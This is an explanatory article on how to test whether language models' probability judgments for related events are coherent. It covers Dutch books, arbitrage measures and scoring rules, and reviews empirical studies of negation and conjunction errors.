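# Do AI models give coherent probabilities for events that depend on one another?

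## What does it mean to represent a dependence between events?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any event, such as a patient having kidney disease or a government falling before the spring. Researchers mostly check these probabilities one question at a time, but events depend on one another. A strike delays shipments, and a recession raises unemployment and lowers tax receipts. Anyone who plans around such events needs to know how likely they are in combination, and a model can be right about each event alone but wrong about the combination.

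### One pair of events

Suppose a company is waiting for a shipment. A forecaster puts the chance that it arrives late (event A) at 40% and the chance that dockworkers at the port go on strike (event B) at 50%, so P(A) = 0.4 and P(B) = 0.5. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of one event regardless of whether the other happens.

The joint probability, P(A and B), is the probability that both events happen. The conditional probability, P(A given B), is the probability of a late shipment supposing that there is a strike. A division links the two:

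P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The marginal probabilities limit the joint probability but do not determine it. Write x for P(A and B). Then the probability of a late shipment without a strike is 0.4 − x, the probability of a strike without a delay is 0.5 − x, and the probability of neither is 0.1 + x. No probability can be negative, so x must lie between 0 and 0.4. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For any two events, the joint probability is at most the smaller of the two marginals and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative.

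The forecaster's choice of x within this range determines how the two events depend on each other. If they are independent, learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and the joint probability is the product of the marginals, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.30 instead. Then P(A given B) is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6, and P(A given not B) is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2. News of a strike raises the chance of a delay from 40% to 60%, and news that the dockworkers have settled lowers it to 20%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each case, is 0.4, as the law of total probability requires. Dependence also runs in both directions. Learning that the shipment is late raises the probability of a strike from 0.5 to 0.75, without implying that late shipments cause strikes.

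Correlation expresses the strength of the dependence as one number between −1 and 1, with zero for independent events. For two yes-or-no events it is the gap between the joint probability and the product of the marginals, divided by a scaling term:

(0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41

Here are four forecasters who agree on both marginals and differ about everything else.

| View of the dependence | P(A and B) | P(A given B) | P(A given not B) | P(neither) | Correlation |
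|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and strike never coincide | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.82 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A strike makes delay likelier | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Delay only ever comes with a strike | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

(The correlation cannot reach 1 here. Strikes are more probable than delays, so some strikes must pass without one.)

Checking each question separately cannot distinguish these forecasters. The usual check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the standard illustration, in which a model is calibrated if 80% of the propositions to which it assigns a probability of 80% are true. If the same forecasts were made for a hundred ports, and 40 had late shipments and 50 had strikes, all four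 forecasters would be perfectly calibrated on both questions. They would also tie on any other score that treats the questions separately, and only a score for the joint outcome could distinguish them. Yet one forecaster tells the company that a delay and a strike will never happen together, while another tells it that they will at 40 of the hundred ports.

The gap widens with the number of events. Ten events have ten marginal probabilities but 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes.

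### Fit, truth and action

One can ask whether a forecaster's probabilities for dependent events are consistent with one another, whether they match what happens, and whether the forecaster acts on them. A model may pass one of these tests and fail another.

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Every row of the table is coherent. A forecaster who gave 0.4 for a late shipment and 0.45 for a late shipment together with a strike would be incoherent, because the shipment is late in every case where both happen. Incoherence of this kind exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes as a combination of bets that guarantees the other side a profit.

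People readily make this mistake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. Most of them (85%) judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and found it among professionals too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group gave 0.47% to the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

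A connection between two events seems to strongly affect how people judge their joint probability. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. They suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the higher conditional probability raises their joint estimate. Later psychologists combined people's answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Zhu and Griffiths applied the same sums to language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024).

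Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who says a fair coin has a 0.6 probability of heads and 0.4 of tails, which is coherent but false. The forecaster who treats strikes and delays as independent is also coherent but wrong if in fact both occur at 30 ports in a hundred. Psychologists call agreement with the world "correspondence", and Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list it with coherence as one of two "gold standards" for judgment. A tester can check coherence using only the forecaster's answers, but needs outcomes, data or a problem with a known solution to check accuracy.

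Calibration measures how well probabilities match actual frequencies, and calibrated probabilities can still be incoherent. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) objects that even trivially incoherent estimators can be calibrated, and that calibration depends on which questions the evaluator happens to use. The port example shows both problems. Suppose the true probability of both a delay and a strike is 0.30, and a forecaster answers "40%" when asked whether the shipment will be late, whether there will be a strike, whether both will happen, and whether neither will. The true frequencies are 40%, 50%, 30% and 40%, which average 40%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But if a delay, a strike and the two together all have probability 0.4, then neither event ever happens without the other, and the probability of "neither" has to be 0.6, not the 0.4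 the forecaster gave. If the evaluator drops the strike question, only about 37% of the remaining events happen, so the forecaster is no longer perfectly calibrated.

A dependence between events should also affect the actions a model recommends. Suppose the company can pay $1,000 for a backup delivery that would save it $3,000 if the shipment came late. The backup is worth buying when the probability of delay is above one third, so at 0.4 the company should buy it. If the company then learns that there will be no strike, a forecaster with a joint probability of 0.30 lowers the probability of delay to 0.2 and should advise against buying, while one who assumes independence stays at 0.4 and still recommends it. A model that states 0.2 and recommends the backup anyway is not basing its recommendation on the probability it gave.

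Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested for this kind of disconnection with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked a model for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability sums up all the relevant information the model has, then also knowing the decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis. Knowing the decision did improve the prediction, so the stated probabilities left out some relevant information the models had. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The same framework also requires that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift toward actions that help when the disease is present.

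### Getting a probability out of a model

All of these tests depend on elicitation, which is how a researcher gets probabilities from a model. Keeling and Street sort elicitation methods into three groups and illustrate them with the fact that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in a statement in three ways. The simplest is to ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the model's answer, say 75%, as its confidence. The second is to ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", that suggests a confidence of about 95%. The third uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes each one. The researcher asks whether the statement is true or false and reads off the probability of the token "True".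 *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides this probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False" gives a confidence of 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does much the same with the four answer letters.

These methods are not interchangeable. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence the model stated in the same run. Researchers also disagree about which method is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached conflicting conclusions, and finds that the result can depend on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical.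 A finding that a model is incoherent therefore applies to that model under the particular method used to obtain its probabilities.

Counting answers from a hundred separate conversations about the shipment and a hundred about the strike gives two marginal probabilities. It doesn't show how the events depend on each other, because no answer in one set is paired with an answer in the other. The researcher has to ask about the two events together. Counts also vary with temperature, a user setting that controls how predictable a model's choice of tokens is. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4 at a temperature of 1 will answer "Yes" about 60 times in a hundred. At 0.5 it will answer "Yes" about 69 times, and at temperatures near zero it will almost always do so. Keeling and Street point out that a degree of belief, if a model has one, should not depend on a setting that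 the user chooses. They suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice.

It also matters whether related questions share a conversation. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asks each question in a separate call, so the model never sees one answer while producing another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this too, then repeats the questions within a single chat. The single chat is a weaker test because a model that has just written 0.4 and 0.5 can use arithmetic to make its next number fit. With separate calls, however, chance variation between answers can look like incoherence. To address this, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks each question five times in separate contexts and averages the results.

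Whatever the method, a researcher sees answers and has to infer any belief behind them. Keeling and Street doubt that this inference is safe, because a stated number is one of several that the model might have produced by chance. Token probabilities are no more direct as evidence of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Are language models rational?* that these probabilities concern how a text continues, and that a model that has learned only to continue text is not required to track the truth. They think later training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and they still propose an account of strength of belief that starts from token probabilities.

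Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a model's answers reflect an underlying belief. They used 500 cases from each of three fields: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number to each case, representing the supposed belief, and checked whether the number inferred from some answers predicted the rest. It did so well for highly capable models, and for the best of these, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It had much less for weak models. A stated probability from a strong model is therefore decent evidence of how that model will behave, while a weak model's contradictions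 may come partly from the way it turns a belief into a number. However, each case had only one unknown, so the study cannot show whether a model's answers about two events at once come from anything like a single joint distribution.

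## How can incoherence be measured without knowing what happened?

A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.40 to a late shipment and 0.45 to a late shipment together with a strike is incoherent, whatever happens. A tester can therefore find such contradictions even in forecasts about 2035, or about events whose outcome nobody will ever record. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out a complete test for these contradictions, which treats each probability as the price of a bet.

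### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster has to trade at the probabilities it states. If a ticket pays $1 when the shipment is late, a stated probability of 0.40 means anyone can buy that ticket from the forecaster or sell it to the forecaster for 40 cents. Given the two numbers above, a bettor can buy a ticket on "late" for 40 cents and sell one on "late with a strike" for 45 cents, gaining 5 cents up front. If the shipment is late with a strike, the two payouts cancel out. If it is late without a strike, the bettor collects another dollar, and if it is on time, neither ticket pays. The bettor gains at least 5 cents in every case, so this pair of trades is a Dutch book.

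By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities stated for any finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

The proof starts from the atoms, the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish. A shipment and a strike give four atoms, because each can happen or not. The incidence matrix, M, has a 1 where an event happens in an atom and a 0 where it doesn't.

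| Event | Late, strike | Late, no strike | On time, strike | On time, no strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late and strike | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the number of $1 tickets that the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. If atom j turns out to be the true one, the bettor's profit is

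Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If the probabilities are coherent, some distribution over the atoms produces them. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so the average profit on any combination of tickets is zero. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every atom, so there is no Dutch book.

Proving the other half, that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, requires some geometry. Each column of the matrix is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and it is the forecast someone would give if they already knew the outcome. A forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these columns, with the probabilities of the atoms as weights. Predd, Osherson and colleagues credit this description to de Finetti and prove it in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). The weighted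 averages fill a convex shape, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

An incoherent forecast p lies outside the shape. Let q be the nearest point inside it, and let the bettor choose the stakes b = q − p, buying tickets on events that p prices below q and selling tickets on those it prices above. Now take any column v. The angle at q between the direction of v and the direction of p must be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from q towards v would land closer to p. It follows that

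b · (v − p) ≥ b · (q − p) = |q − p|² > 0

The left-hand side is the bettor's profit in that atom. It is positive for every column, so the stakes form a Dutch book.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A Dutch book shows that answers conflict but not how badly, because a bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore cap the total stake at 1 and look for the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee:

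ℓ(p) = max over b, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

They call this quantity the arbitrage profit. A computer finds it by choosing the stakes and a number t to make t as large as possible while keeping the profit in every atom at least t. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the shipment example, the bettor makes 5 cents on two $1 tickets, so the arbitrage profit is 0.025.

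The guaranteed profit is also a lower bound on the distance from p to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest gap between corresponding probabilities. Take any coherent forecast q and the distribution over atoms behind it. The bettor's guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit under that distribution, Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ). Because the total stake is at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ. This holds for every coherent q, including the one closest to p.

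The bettor can in fact reach that limit. The average profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the probabilities of the atoms, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Under those conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

max over b of min over π of b · (Mπ − p) = min over π of max over b of b · (Mπ − p)

Here π is a distribution over the atoms and Mπ is the coherent forecast it produces. On the right, the best the bettor can do against a given π is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap. Hence

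ℓ(p) = min over coherent q of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|

An arbitrage profit of 0.025 thus means that to make the answers coherent, at least one must change by 0.025, and none has to change by more. In the shipment example, changing both answers to 0.425 makes them coherent.

Suppose a model gives 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. The bettor sells half a ticket on each, takes in 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and pays out 0.5 whatever happens, for a profit of 0.1 on a total stake of 1. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5, which differs from the model's forecast by the same 0.1 on both answers.

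Andrews and Sarkar give a less obvious case from their own data. They asked language models about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the tickets bought pays exactly what the bettor owes on the ticket sold, and otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, which is 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.0111. Raising the first two answers and lowering the third by that amount makes the first two add up to the third.

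As both cases show, arbitrage profits are smaller than the errors that cause them. A sum that was off by 0.2 gave a profit of 0.1 because the error was split between two answers, and a sum that was off by 0.033 gave 0.011 because the error was split among three. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding changes each answer by at most 0.00005 and can't create a profit larger than that, which is far less than either profit here.

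*Revealed Rationality* makes a general case for evaluating AI systems in this way. Many tests of language models check selected rules of probability, and a model can pass all of them while breaking a rule that the tester left out. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), for instance, applies a list of separate checks, though its measure of violation also rests on arbitrage. De Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so an arbitrage profit of zero means that some distribution fits every answer, and no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction. The method requires no outcomes or human ratings. A thorough test needs too many questions for human subjects, but a tester can easily generate them for a language model. *Revealed Rationality* extends the argument to choices as well. Afriat's theorem identifies when purchases at different prices could all maximise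 a single utility function, and a theorem by Echenique and Saito does the same for probabilities and preferences together. The paper also proposes using the resulting measures as penalties in training.

### Bets on conditional probabilities

De Finetti extended the scheme to conditional probabilities with bets that become void if the condition fails. A ticket on "late given a strike" at 0.60 costs 60 cents. If there is a strike, it pays $1 for a late shipment and nothing for a punctual one. If there is no strike, the buyer gets the 60 cents back.

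These tickets show why the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B), has to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.50 for a strike, 0.60 for a late shipment given a strike, and 0.20 for both happening. The rule requires 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for the last probability, and a bettor can exploit the difference with three trades.

| Trade | Strike, late | Strike, on time | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
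| Buy "late and strike" at 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sell "late given a strike" at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Sell 0.6 of a ticket on "strike" at 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Checking a stated conditional probability is still a linear problem, because a claim such as P(A given B) = 0.5 only requires that the atoms where A and B both occur have half the total probability of the atoms where B occurs. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) turns conditional statements into constraints on the atoms in this way. It gives P(A given B) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A) = 0.1 as an example of an impossible set. The first two make the joint probability of A and B 0.25, which is more than the probability of A alone.

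An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent when all the probabilities are unconditional. This no longer holds when some are conditional, because the product rule multiplies two of the answers together and the set of coherent answers is then not convex. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.2 for a strike, 0.2 for a late shipment given a strike, and 0.04 for both, and another gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. Both forecasters are coherent, but their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, which are incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A researcher who averages a model's answers over several runs may therefore introduce a contradiction that none of the runs contained.

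The guaranteed profit also stops being a simple distance, because an error in a conditional probability counts only in proportion to the probability of the condition. If the condition isn't met, the bet is cancelled. The measure can even miss a plain contradiction. Suppose a model gives 0.6 for "late given a strike" and 0.6 for "on time given a strike", and the tester asks nothing else. A bettor who sells both tickets gains 20 cents if there is a strike but nothing if there isn't, so the guaranteed profit is zero. If the tester also asks for the probability of a strike and the model answers 0.5, the bettor can sell a fifth of a ticket on the strike as well and make 10 cents either way. Testers who use conditional questions should therefore also ask for the probabilities of the conditions.

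### If nobody bets

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected from language models, and they treat the profits only as a measure of incoherence. A reader might fairly ask why a hypothetical trading loss should count against a forecaster.

The best reply comes from a second theorem, which is about accuracy rather than money. Each answer's score is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's total is the sum of these scores, and lower is better. (Their mean is the Brier score.) A forecaster who gives 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite totals 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever happens. A forecaster who gives 0.5 and 0.5 totals 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second forecaster does better in both cases, so the first is certain to lose some accuracy, whether or not anyone bets.

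De Finetti established this for squared error, and Predd and colleagues prove it for every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best only when forecasters report what they believe. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores strictly better in every possible outcome. No coherent forecast has a rival that does at least as well in every outcome. For squared error, the proof uses the same nearest point q as before. Because the angle at q is at least 90 degrees, every outcome v satisfies

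|v − p|² ≥ |v − q|² + |q − p|²

The forecast q therefore beats p by at least the squared distance between them, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. They assume that a forecast's total score is the sum of its scores on the separate events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later results that don't need this assumption.

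The scoring rule has to be proper. Absolute error, for example, does not penalize the contradiction in assigning 0.6 to both an event and its complement. Those forecasts score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as 0.5 and 0.5. Absolute error is also a poor score because it rewards people for misreporting their beliefs. Predd and colleagues show that someone who believes 0.6 can lower their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65.

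The dominance theorem answers the objection in principle, but the gain in accuracy can be tiny. For the three stock-return answers, the nearest coherent forecast reduces the summed squared error by only about 0.0004. The theorem also leaves room for an incoherent forecast to be more accurate than some coherent ones. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.6 for the event and 0.6 for its complement has a summed squared error of 0.52, while the coherent forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 has an error of 1.62.

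### What a tester can and cannot check

An arbitrage profit of zero is not evidence of accuracy, since coherent forecasts can be false. It also applies only to the questions asked. If a model gives 0.40 for a late shipment and 0.50 for a strike, the profit is zero. If the model then gives 0.45 for both happening together, the profit rises above zero, because both events together can't be more likely than the late shipment alone. Adding questions can raise the figure but never lower it, so figures from studies that use different sets of events aren't directly comparable. *Revealed Rationality* says a tester should give the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it's unclear whether a model's answers should agree when it plays two different forecasters. The paper does count conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question as a violation of coherence.

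The size of the linear program is also a problem. It has a constraint for every atom, and n events can produce as many as 2ⁿ atoms, or about a trillion for 40 events. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by building their events from a few ranges, so 14 questions about one day's return involve only four atoms.

Deciding whether a set of stated probabilities is coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability, and in general it is NP-complete. If the answers are coherent, a short proof exists, because a distribution over at most n + 1 atoms is enough to reproduce n probabilities, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a distribution quickly. The difficulty comes from the logical relations between the statements. If a model gives probability 1 to each of a hundred complicated statements, its answers are coherent only if all hundred can be true at once. Deciding that is the satisfiability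 problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

A language model can also answer far more questions than anyone could list. Situational Intelligence's summary of *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) describes the problem of verifying whether a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are consistent, and whether this can be done in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The summary connects this to AI safety, where some people hope to rely on a system's honest predictions of unwanted events.

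*On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) examines whether a single joint distribution fits two compact programs, one computing the probability of each x given each y and the other the probability of each y given each x. If no probability is zero, any conflict shows up in some choice of two values of x and two of y. For yes-or-no events, this means conflicts can be found by comparing odds ratios. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 for a late shipment if there is a strike and 0.2 if there isn't. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 6. The model's probabilities of a strike given a late shipment and given a punctual one must have the same odds ratio, as 0.75 and 1/3 do. If it gives 0.75 and 0.5 instead, the odds ratio is 3 and no joint distribution fits all four answers.

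Such a conflict is easy to confirm once found, but the number of places to look grows exponentially with the length of x and y. Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so any conflict between the programs has a short proof, but no known method always finds one quickly. When some probabilities can be zero, a conflict may run through a long chain of values, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Emerson's programs are general enough to simulate many neural networks. A tester can therefore use one example to prove that a model is incoherent, but has no efficient general way to certify that all its possible answers agree.

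These results also raise doubts about whether full coherence is a reasonable demand. A coherent forecaster must give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, because it is true in every possible outcome. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might sensibly give a probability of 0.1 that it is a 7, but the only coherent answers are 0 and 1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for reasoners with limited time. In an imagined market, the reasoner sets daily prices for shares in mathematical statements, each worth $1 if its statement is true. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities, and it may revise them each day as it proves more. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can earn unlimited profits over time. Dutch books may exist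 on any given day, as long as no efficient trader can keep exploiting them forever. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and shows that the algorithm learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the statements one by one.

This standard is fairer to a limited reasoner, but it is of little use for testing a language model. It concerns profits over an unlimited number of days, while a test collects only a finite batch of answers. A trader with a limited stake can make only a limited profit from that batch, so the batch can't show that a model fails the standard, however contradictory the answers are.

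## Do models obey the basic rules for pairs of events?

The simplest coherence tests compare the probabilities a model gives for two events and their combinations. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, "A or B" can't be less probable than A, and "A and B" can't be more probable than A. These rules are easy to satisfy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question breaks none of them.

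### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths used a more demanding set of questions about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather in England in 2025 and half were about politics and society, such as Britain leaving the EU and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 separately for the probability of A, B, both, each without the other, and at least one. They then combined the answers into eight sums that would each equal zero if the probabilities were coherent.

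The size of the error depended on the signs in the sum. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), averaged close to the correct value of zero. Sums with one extra plus sign, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), were positive, and those with two extra plus signs were off by about twice as much. People's answers show the same pattern. Errors were smaller for larger models and at a temperature of zero, but no model was fully coherent.

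This is what happens when answers lie too close to the middle of the scale. The forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three kinds of sum. Zhu and Griffiths explain the milder version with the "Bayesian sampler", a model from psychology. It assumes that a person has coherent underlying beliefs but can't read them off directly. The person instead imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and blends the result with a prior expectation centred on one half. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average answer is

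(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The forecaster from the shipment example believes 0.4 for a delay, 0.5 for a strike, 0.3 for both, 0.6 for at least one, and 0.2 for a strike without a delay. The stated answers become 0.42, 0.50, 0.34, 0.58 and 0.26. The balanced sum is still zero (0.42 + 0.50 − 0.34 − 0.58 = 0), but the unbalanced sum is 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10. The prior adds 0.1 to every answer, and these additions cancel only when the sum adds as many answers as it subtracts.

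The sampler also predicts how answers vary when a tester repeats a question. Their variance should be

Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

which is largest when θ is one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times and found this inverted U in all four models. It is weak evidence for the sampler, though, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary whatever produces them. Zhu and Griffiths also concede that their data can't separate the sampler from a rival theory in which random noise corrupts coherent beliefs. They prefer the sampler because, under some assumptions, predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text.

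The sampler makes another prediction that they didn't test. In the example, its average answers for an event and its opposite are 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which add up to 1. If the sampler describes language models, their answers for an event and its opposite should also add up to 1 on average over many questions.

### An event and its opposite

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven models on 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. Freedman and Toni wrote the claims with GPT-4o's help and checked them by hand. Each claim came with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version. Even the strongest model did badly on negations. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-4o's total was off by more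 than 5 points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 46%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was off by more than 15 points in about 90%. Asking models to think step by step made almost no difference on average.

These figures don't show the direction of the error. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured it in *OptimismBench* for 16 newer models, using 60 scenarios such as a clothing shop that starts selling online. They asked for the probability that the venture succeeds and, separately, that it doesn't. For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short of 100% by 5 and 8 points. The gap disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate. Errors that lean one way across 60 scenarios don't cancel out, so the simple sampler can't explain them.

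When a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, Cho and Koshiyama call the excess "optimism". But the excess could equally come from overstating failure, because the formula is the same if success and failure are swapped. Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic in their ranking, although in a smaller run it gave success an average of about 48% and failure about 56%.

The direction of the error can also depend on how the researcher gets the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They read the answers of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. On average, its token probabilities for "yes" added up to 0.26 less than 1, while the probabilities it wrote out added up to 0.05 more than 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its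 negation.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can satisfy negation consistency by refusing to commit to either a claim or its negation. Like the 50% forecaster, such a model doesn't help anyone make a decision.

### Adding a detail

In Freedman and Toni's test, GPT-4o gave the narrower version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 66% of pairs, and the broader version a higher probability in 74%. The averages across the seven models were 58% and 72%. These rates understate the models' coherence because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. It is coherent to give 85% to both a claim and a slightly narrower one, though it may be imprecise.

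Newer models seem to do much better on conjunctions. Cho and Koshiyama report violation rates in English of 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The test is small, with 50 questions in ten sets, so a difference of five points between models means little. They also tested three of the models in nine other languages, and the violation rates stayed low.

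The conjunction fallacy is famous, and Tversky and Kahneman's Linda puzzle appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may know the answer to the puzzle without applying the rule elsewhere. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original puzzle and wrongly in all 500 with an edited version, so its success on the original didn't predict how it would handle a close variant. Swapping the order of the options never changed its choice. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, though one puzzle and one rewrite can't rule out that something in the new wording misled the model.

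Cho and Koshiyama also tested models on sequences of four versions of a scenario. The evidence pointed more strongly in one direction with each version, so the probability should have risen or fallen steadily. In English, the five models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 27.8% to 33.3% of comparisons. The highest rate in any other language was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage corrects violations of one-step rules more easily than inconsistency over several steps.

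No probability axiom forbids these reversals, although they are listed with violations of the axioms. Probability theory doesn't require a third year of experience to improve a founder's chances. Someone who believes it lowers them may be wrong about business, but nobody can make a Dutch book against that belief. The reversals therefore measure whether models judge the direction of a dependence sensibly and steadily, which is closer to accuracy than to coherence. Models of very different strength also have nearly the same rate of reversals, which is odd. Part of that rate may come from steps in the sequences that aren't clearly better or worse news than the step before.

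### GPT-5 compared with people

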